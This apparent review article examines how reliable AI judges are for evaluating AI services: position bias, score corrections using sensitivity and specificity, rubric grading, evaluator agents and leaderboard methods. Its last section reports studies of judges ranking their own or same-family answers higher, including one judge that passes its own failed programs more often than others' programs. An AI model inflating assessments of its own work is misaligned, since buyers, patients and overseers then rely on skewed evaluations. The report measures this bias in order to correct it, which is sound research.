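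This measure can miss errors that cancel out, as when a judge wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped includes both kinds of error. The median share across judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, so judges were typically less stable on the harder comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on them. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs, but they had deliberately used pairs of very similar answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

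Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had repeatability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10, the level that Norman and colleagues treat as severe. They were the two most repeatable judges in the audit. On JudgeBench, Qwen changed 37% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, yet its repeatability was 0.979.

High repeatability partly reflects the temperature setting. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench with random variation left on. Repeatability ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Removing the variation didn't make the judges more accurate. On a test of whether summaries matched their source articles, the best judge averaged 79.4% in single runs with variation and 79.2% without it. A majority vote over three varied runs reached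 80.6%, so combining varied runs may improve accuracy more than removing the variation.

Length bias was small. All 21 judges scored below 0.011 on a measure of how much length affects the verdict, and 17 scored below 0.005. This is good news after the padding results of 2023, but Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers of different lengths and a single set of instructions. They didn't test answers padded to win.

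Telling a judge to ignore a bias can make it call ties when one answer is better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compared better answers in plain text with worse answers that had citations, and gave judges increasingly strict instructions not to be swayed by the citations. The worse answers won less often, but some judges began to call ties instead of picking the better answer. On one set of questions, the better answer's win rate fell by 89 percentage points for Claude and 98 for GPT-5.5 between the loosest and strictest instructions. A judge that calls everything a tie shows no position, length or citation bias, but it can't help consumers choose between services.

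### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right in 85% of cases can still misstate a service's pass rate by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The errors for two services can go in opposite directions, so the judge is certain to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points.

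The evaluator can do better by measuring two error rates separately. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Estimating them takes a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have marked. The pass rate that the judge reports is then

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity),

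and solving for the true pass rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly passes 30% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. It therefore overrates services whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates those above that. If the error rates are the same for all services, the judge still ranks them in the correct order, but the gaps between their scores shrink.

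The order can reverse when the error rates differ by service. One service may write more persuasive wrong answers than another, for example, which lowers the judge's specificity for that service. In this invented case, A is the better service:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 69% | 72% |
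| Corrected with the service's own error rates | 70% | 65% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 75% |

The judge passes 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69% of A's outputs and 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 72% of B's, so B appears to win. Correcting each score with its own error rates puts A back ahead. Correcting both with A's rates, or any other shared pair, widens B's false lead. A shared correction divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which is between 0 and 1 for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect.

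This has happened with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

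Separate corrections didn't fully solve the problem. Dividing by a J close to zero magnifies every sampling error, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it by comparing the judge's marks on the labelled answers with its marks on the rest. It got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at 14.9 points, three times the true figure. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most favourable number.

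Error rates may also vary within a service, for example between billing and technical questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that allows error rates to differ across groups of outputs, but each group then needs enough human labels of its own.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels are the expensive part of evaluation, and an AI judge can replace only some of them. Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is right no more often than the service it rates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge marks.

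Suppose a service gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the judge marks 90% of the good outputs and 90% of the bad ones correctly. It will fail 90 of the 100 bad outputs, but also 90 of the 900 good ones. Half of its "fail" verdicts are therefore false alarms, and only human review can establish that share.

For pass-or-fail scores, the judge can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In this example ρ² is 0.39, so each label is worth up to 1.6. For service A in the table above, ρ² is 0.48 and each label is worth up to 1.9, even though the judge is right about 87% of A's outputs and A is right only 70% of the time. Estimating the difference between A and B to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 670 human labels for each service without a judge, and about 350 with the best possible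 use of one.

The proof assumes that the evaluator picks at random which outputs to label. It also allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the service, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to four. But in Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

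The formula that Lee and colleagues use can need more labels than PPI++, but it stays accurate when the calibration and test sets contain different mixes of good and bad outputs, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. With a judge like the one in their example and a reported pass rate of 30%, the formula needs about 200 labelled outputs to give a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of output, good or bad, adds most to the uncertainty.

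### Validating a judge before use

Norman and colleagues turn their results into a five-step protocol for anyone who plans to use an AI judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Run every comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that the system can't simply return a stored verdict.
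4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first step should also require both figures to cover the same verdicts, because the audit's results show how much ties matter. The threshold in the fifth step is also loose. A judge with a position bias of 0.10 picks one position 60% of the time, which could easily decide a close contest between two services.

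Other tests cover faults that these steps miss. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives judges pairs of identical answers, where any preference is an error. Zheng and colleagues' judges passed this check in 2023, always calling identical answers a tie. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also checks how the software handles replies with no readable verdict. If the software counts those replies as failures by the service without flagging them, a formatting problem in the judge will lower the service's score.

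The protocol also validates a judge only in general, but the reversals above happened because the judge's error rates differed between services. Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each service, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between any two services they compare. This requires human labels for every service. A site that rated ten agents with 200 labels each would need 2,000 labels. Even if it used its judge as well as possible, the 95% margin of error on a score like service A's would be about 4.6 points either way.

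## Marking professional work against a written standard

Norman and colleagues tested judges mostly on short answers. Many companies buy AI services to produce reports, spreadsheets and legal memos, and need to know whether a judge can mark such work as a professional would. Recent studies suggest that this depends at least as much on the written standard as on the judge.

### Experts compare finished work

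*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional work that OpenAI built in autumn 2025. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and were collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. The average task takes an expert seven hours. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

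For these 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts judged each deliverable as a whole instead of adding up points, and considered appearance as well as correctness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons and did especially well on formatting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its files for errors and visual faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

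Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, built on GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because a grader can score well without examining the work. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work wins, 0 if the human's work wins and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the distance between two verdicts. Tossing a coin would therefore give 50% agreement, and always picking the human's work can give more. If a model's work wins 20% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 70%, a grader that always picked the human's work would reach 75% agreement with the experts (0.70 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5). Both agreement rates were in fact highest for the weakest models, whose work the experts rarely preferred.

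A chance-corrected statistic would deal with this. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar measures less suitable because the verdicts form an ordered scale, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scales. They also found that the grader agreed less with experts when grading work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which may be a sign of family preference.

OpenAI lists 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, and they are not counted in the 65.7%. The grader has no internet access, so it can't mark a task that involves finding music online. It can run Python code, but three software tasks need other programming languages. It also handles sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts can make a document look different to the grader than to a customer. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main grading method.

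### How GDPval-AA ranks current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the 220 public tasks for a ranking called GDPval-AA. The ranking compares models with each other instead of with professionals, and AI judges replace the experts. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, the first version had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company introduced a rotating panel of judges in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

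Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Each model works as an agent for up to 250 turns, with web search and an isolated computer for running code, and then submits its files. The software picks two models' submissions for the same task, labels them A and B at random, and sends them to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, with documents as text and as page images, and picks the better submission. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video. Early matches pair each model with a broad mix of opponents, and later ones pair models with similar ratings, because a lopsided match gives little information.

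A statistical model turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first model's work is better is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400)).

Judges make mistakes, so version 2.1 uses a method called Crowd-BT, which adds a term q for the chance that a judge reports the true order. The chance that the judge picks the first model is then

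q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P).

The software looks for the ratings that best fit all the verdicts, with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1600. (One line of the methodology still describes the simpler Bradley–Terry method, which is the same formula with q = 1.)

If a model is rated 1866, 266 points above DeepSeek, its work should be better than DeepSeek's 82% of the time. If judges picked the better work 90% of the time (q = 0.9), they would choose the model's work only 76% of the time, and a method that ignored their mistakes would put its lead at about 200 points. Correcting for judge error therefore widens the gaps between ratings but leaves the order much the same.

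In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each rating has a 95% margin of about ±26 points. A 10-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%, so a buyer should treat these three as tied. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, even the 36-point gap between first and sixth place could be due to chance.

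The margins also don't account for any preference that the three judges share. If all three overrate polished layout, judging more matches won't correct the ratings. The methodology gives no rate of agreement between this panel and human experts. The nearest evidence is the 65.7% for a different judge, OpenAI's grader.

Tests with known answers offer some reassurance. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. But a marketing plan has no answer key, and the result may not carry over to work in which layout and tone matter.

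A ranking also doesn't show a buyer whether the best model's work is good enough to use. Version 2 at least set human performance at 1000, but version 2.1 uses another model as its fixed point. Judging a piece of work without comparing it to others requires a standard to mark it against.

### RAND tests the plain rubric

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, compared five ways of getting a language model to mark work against a rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used four sets of work that experts had already scored:

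- 235 persuasive essays by school students
- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored by how far the chatbot complied
- 48 long answers to specialised biology questions
- 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software

The simplest method is to put the whole rubric into one prompt and ask for a score. The other methods mark each item in a separate call, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, use software to search for the best prompt, or have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. Error is the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale's range, so a one-point mistake on a scale from 0 to 3 counts as 33%.

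The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1, the judge that Dev and colleagues compared with people. The baseline is an older or smaller model using the plain rubric.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Item by item | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
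| Optimised prompt | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Baseline | 28.6% | 34.6% | – | 12.9% |
| Non-expert people | 15.9% | – | 18.7% | – |

The study's headline result, "9 to 25 percentage points", is the reduction in error compared with the baseline, though it is easy to mistake for the error itself. Error fell from 12.9% to 3.8% on the DNA orders and from 34.6% to 9.8% on the harmful requests. The baselines were weak, which made a large reduction easier to achieve. The judge's own error rates, between 4% and 13%, are more useful to a buyer.

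The plain rubric did at least as well as the elaborate methods, apart from a trivial difference on the essays. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt search fitted its artificial examples too closely, and that rewriting a rubric can add noise. Some of the bad results are specific to one judge, though. With the optimised prompt, the other four judges had errors of only 12% to 15% on the harmful requests. Marking item by item also helped a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may follow complicated instructions better.

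The comparison with people is a small pilot. Three administrative assistants each marked 47 essays, and three research assistants with little biology training each marked all 48 biology answers. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the human markers' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant, and it was smaller than 3.5 points, which Dev and colleagues calculated was the smallest difference their essay sample could reliably detect.

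The difference in cost is much clearer. Marking 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost $0.19. At typical rates for online crowd workers, people would still cost about 400 times as much. But these figures exclude the cost of the expert scores needed to check whether the judge marked well.

### Which marks a judge can get right

A judge can also have a low average error and still be useless. Suppose experts give half of a set of essays a 3 and the other half a 4. A judge that gives every essay 3.5 is off by only half a point each time, but it can't tell the better essays from the worse ones.

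In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the work in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The Durham University team had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark physics questions, essays and plots that people had already marked.

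The figures for questions and essays are based on the average of the five models' marks. The last row gives the range of individual results for the three of these models that could read images.

| Work | Help given to the judges | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,151 short questions | None | 13.1% | 0.85 |
| | Correct solution | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| | False solution | 31.7% | 0.77 |
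| 55 sets of essays | None | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| | Mark scheme | 12.9% | −0.04 |
| | Scheme and scored examples | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 1,400 plots | General instructions | 6–10% | 0.84–0.91 |

The judges also did fairly well on another 771 university exam questions without seeing the solutions. Their errors were 20% to 25%, and their rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.69. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers to all the questions, so real students' answers might be harder to mark.

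Yeadon and colleagues created the false solutions by having a model make one change to a correct solution, such as flipping a sign or multiplying by ten. The judges mostly deferred to these false solutions. On 652 questions where people had given the answer full marks, the judges took off an average of 8% of the marks when given the correct solution and 47% when given the false one. A mistake in an evaluator's answer key would therefore lower the scores of services that got the question right.

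Giving the judges correct solutions has a drawback too. Without the solutions, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked as wrong, most of which had a plausible format and a wrong number. With the solutions, that happened only twice, but the number of correct answers that all five marked as zero rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one, and the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook had 9.4. In a separate test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis guards against this with a fixed numerical rule that can pass an answer the judge would reject, but can never fail an answer.

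The essay results show that a low error can be misleading. When the judges saw examples with their marks, their average error fell to 3.2 points out of 100, well below the 6.8 points by which human markers differed from each other. Their ranking of the essays didn't improve, because they had learned what marks people usually give but not which essays deserved them.

The human markers couldn't agree on a ranking either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't judge essays. The average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054. Averaging five markers removes some of the noise, but a standard correction for unreliable marks implies that even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with that average. With 55 sets of essays, the margin of error is about 0.26 either way, so the experiment could barely distinguish a perfect judge from one that ranked essays at random.

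Yeadon and colleagues conclude that validity depends on "criterion-referenceability", meaning how far the features that justify a mark can be made explicit, inspected and applied consistently. The plots support this conclusion. The plots had only a general scale from 0 to 5 and no detailed mark scheme, but anyone can see whether an axis has a label and sensible units. A short standard can therefore work if it refers to visible features, which fits RAND's finding that longer rubrics rarely helped.

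Some of the contrast between plots and essays arises because the plots varied more in quality, and work of very different quality is easier to rank, whatever the criteria. The human marks for plots had a standard deviation of 21.8 points out of 100, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced some poor ones, while the essay marks had a standard deviation of only 6.1. A buyer choosing among several good services has a task closer to ranking the essays.

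Yeadon and colleagues advise evaluators to check whether people can rank the work consistently before automating any marking. This check takes little effort. If two experienced managers rank the same 30 reports in unrelated orders, the company needs to clarify its standard before using an AI judge.

### Three judges mark the same answers

An experiment in finance shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on four kinds of financial task, then had three models mark the answers one agent had produced with GPT-5.2.

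| Section | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using company data | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Financial reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 66.5 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 11.3 |

The first section relies heavily on rubrics that a judge applies. The cryptocurrency section uses the results of simulated trades, such as the return and the largest loss, so the judge has almost no influence. G2 also mixes judged and deterministic measures, and a buyer should expect the judged ones to be less stable.

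The best agent in the main ranking scored 64.3 overall, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Switching to Gemini as the judge would raise the GPT-5.2 agent's score from 61.9 to 66.5, but that score shouldn't be ranked against the 64.3 because the two come from different judges. Yuan and colleagues had no expert marks for these answers, so it isn't clear which judge was most accurate.

The judges differed by 19 points on financial reasoning, even though its problems contain all the information needed and have definite answers. This casts some doubt on the idea that observable criteria are enough. The rubric gives 40% of the marks for the final answer and 60% for the method and calculation, which may leave room for disagreement about partial credit. With only nine problems, a dispute over one or two could also change the score a lot.

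Changing the judge can have little effect on scores when it has a short reference answer to check against. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades Humanity's Last Exam and two other question-and-answer tests. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. The three tests are only part of that index, so scores on the tests may have changed more.

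Scoring by outcome can also mislead, because a stable score can measure the wrong thing. In the cryptocurrency section, seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 whether the market data were clean or full of false signals. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded or just bought and held. Their stable scores are poor evidence of how they would handle a difficult market.

### Evaluators that open the files

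Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that many of these judges fail because they only read the work without checking it. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis tells its rubric judge not to fail an item just because the judge can't open a cited source, so an invented number with a neat citation could pass.

An evaluator agent can look for itself. Suppose a service has produced a sales forecast as a spreadsheet. The evaluator would typically work like this:

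1. It turns the request into requirements that it can test, such as "covers all 12 months" and "uses the 2025 sales data".
2. It finds the relevant files and opens them.
3. It runs a check for each requirement, for example by recalculating the totals or comparing the inputs with the original data.
4. It records the result along with the evidence, such as the cell that contains a wrong number.
5. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it tries another check.
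6. It gives a verdict for each requirement and combines them into a score.

Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues tested this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They gave three coding agents 55 AI development tasks with a total of 365 requirements, then compared the judgments of an evaluator agent and an ordinary AI judge with the consensus of three human experts. The evaluator agent agreed with the consensus about 90% of the time, and the ordinary judge about 70%. Much of the gain came from tools for mapping the project, finding the right files and reading them. The evaluator agent took about two hours and cost $31, compared with 86.5 hours and about $1,300 for the human experts.

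The models involved are long out of date, and the tasks suited the method. For example, anyone who can open a folder can easily check whether a program saved its results in the right place. Later gains have been uneven. You and colleagues also list cost, delay, security and privacy as problems, because an evaluator agent makes many calls to a model and needs access to files and tools.

OpenAI's GDPval grader could run code but still agreed with experts only 65.7% of the time. Running code can reveal a wrong total, but it can't show which of two sound reports a client would prefer. Tools also introduce new errors, because a missing font or an unsupported programming language in the evaluator's set-up can look like a fault in the work.

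In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test from Artificial Analysis, agents write memos and other documents for 120 private tasks. Three AI judges mark the work on each task against a rubric of 44 to 90 yes-or-no criteria. In a separate check, one model lists statements that the case documents contradict or don't support, and a second model reviews the list and can dismiss any item. If even one serious fabrication remains, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis added the check after lawyers in preference studies named such fabrications as a main reason for rejecting otherwise thorough work.

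The check covers only the case documents, not citations to statutes and court decisions. A memo that relied on a court case that doesn't exist could pass unless a rubric criterion happened to catch it.

A long rubric also makes the headline score sensitive to small errors by the judge. The score gives credit only when a judge passes every criterion, and the median task has 55. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria, independently of each other, perfect work on a 55-criterion task would score only 58% (0.99⁵⁵). It would score 89% if the score allowed one failed criterion, and 98% if it allowed two. Artificial Analysis also publishes scores with these allowances, and a buyer should read them alongside the headline score.

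## AI judges that rank their own medical answers higher

Many AI judges run on models from companies whose products they rate. For example, GDPval-AA's panel includes an Anthropic model, and Anthropic made the top-ranked model in late November. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges favor their own medical answers or those of models from the same family. A misleading comparison could lead a hospital to choose a less safe model.

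### Eight models rank each other's answers

The test used 620 questions that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. The questions cover 30 specialties and concern decisions about patient care. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, each wrote one answer to every question.

The same eight models then acted as judges. For each question, each judge saw all eight answers in random order and without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst with no ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

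Counting how often a model ranks itself first would be a poor test of bias, because the best model should often come first. Ansari and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed and change the judge:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the model ranks its answer higher than the others do. Here is an invented example with four models and one question:

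| Judge | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | D's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer Rank Bias | +0.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.00 |

The other judges give B's answer ranks of 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.33. B gives it rank 1, so its bias is 2.33 − 1 = +1.33. Model A also ranks its own answer first, but its bias is small because the others mostly agree. Model D ranks its own answer third, but its bias is +1 because all the other judges rank that answer last.

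### The size of the effect

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges favoured their own answers. The two rank columns below are calculated from the published average ranks and win rates. The last column compares scores instead, and a positive figure means the model scored its own answer more generously than the other judges did.

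| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the others | Answer Rank Bias | Difference in score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
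| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

A benchmark judged only by GPT-5.6 Sol would rank Sol among the best models, while the other seven judges put it in the middle. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

Comparing models by the size of their bias is risky because the measure has a ceiling. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 at 2.0 on average, so it could rank itself at most one place higher, and it did so almost every time. Its figure of +0.97 therefore isn't good evidence that it is a fairer judge than Sol.

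Averaging over all eight judges reduces the bias but does not remove it. Sol came fourth in the combined ranking, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Without each model's vote on its own answers, Sonnet 5 would move ahead of Sol.

An AI judge can also give its own answers low scores and still rank them high. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but it marked its rivals' answers down even more, so it usually ranked its own near the top.

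Hiding the models' names made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges must be responding mostly to something in the text, such as its style or medical reasoning. Removing the five criteria and asking only for an overall ranking didn't help either. The bias on the 100 questions in that test was 1.26 places, and it was statistically clear for seven of the eight judges.

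Ansari and colleagues also had the models conduct 200 consultations with a patient played by another AI. The bias there was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

Holding the answer fixed controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose one model has correctly learned that a drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease, and the other seven haven't. It will warn against the drug and rank its own answer first. The others will rank that answer lower, so the model will have the same high Answer Rank Bias that it would have if it were wrong about the drug.

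Random errors are a less likely explanation for the medical result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, which would produce a positive bias for weak models and a negative one for strong models such as Claude Opus 5. Instead, all eight models showed a positive bias. Much of the effect could still occur because a model's answers and verdicts reflect the same opinions. Checking whether those opinions are correct requires an outside standard, and the physicians' review of the answers isn't finished.

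*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) calls self-preference legitimate when the judge's own output is better and harmful when it is worse. Tasks with known answers make it possible to tell the two apart. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for the harmful kind in programming, where automatic tests had already established which programs worked. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. The ratio compares small error rates, though, because GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right overall.

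On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against criteria that physicians wrote, self-preference moved some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In programming, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.7 times as likely to excuse its own failures as those of unrelated models, but in medicine it was slightly less likely to.

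Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even harmful self-preference is easy to overestimate. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. It may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and it might have picked a wrong answer from another source just as readily.

Their test replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the competing answer the same. The bias is then

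P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers almost as often, a difference of 0.3 points. The larger Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' about 42% of the time. Confusion about the question doesn't explain this 23.3-point difference.

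Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, it reduced the measured self-preference by 89.6%. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The average includes some reductions of more than 100%, where a judge ranked its own wrong answers lower than other models' wrong answers. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

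The remaining bias was often larger in larger models. Among the Qwen 2.5 models on MMLU, it rose from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The 10.4% can't be used to adjust the medical result because all the models in the study are now well behind the leading ones. A similar test in medicine would check whether a model ranks its own poor answers above other models' answers that physicians considered equally poor.

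Not all models favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that two other AI judges had scored as nearly equal. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured the others, and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, while in pairs that didn't include its own, it consistently chose a typical answer 42% of the time. These results depend on whether the paired answers really were equal, and human experts agreed with the AI judges on 80% of a deliberately difficult sample.

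Yang and colleagues also asked the more biased models to compare answers on five separate qualities and take a majority vote, instead of scoring each answer alone. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Preference for models from the same maker

In the medical test, judges ranked the two answers from their own maker an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other makers did. This average combines judges' rankings of their own answers with their rankings of answers from their maker's other model, so Ansari and colleagues don't claim separate evidence of family preference. If it weights both kinds of ranking equally, a rough estimate from the 1.22 and 1.27 averages is that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher, and the other model's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other makers did. Excluding only the exact model under test would then leave most of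 the problem in place.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI judges prefer answers from their own model family, using four families of open models and 9,312 pairwise comparisons. No judge rated its own answers. The paper's main contribution is to correct a common measure of this bias that compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families.

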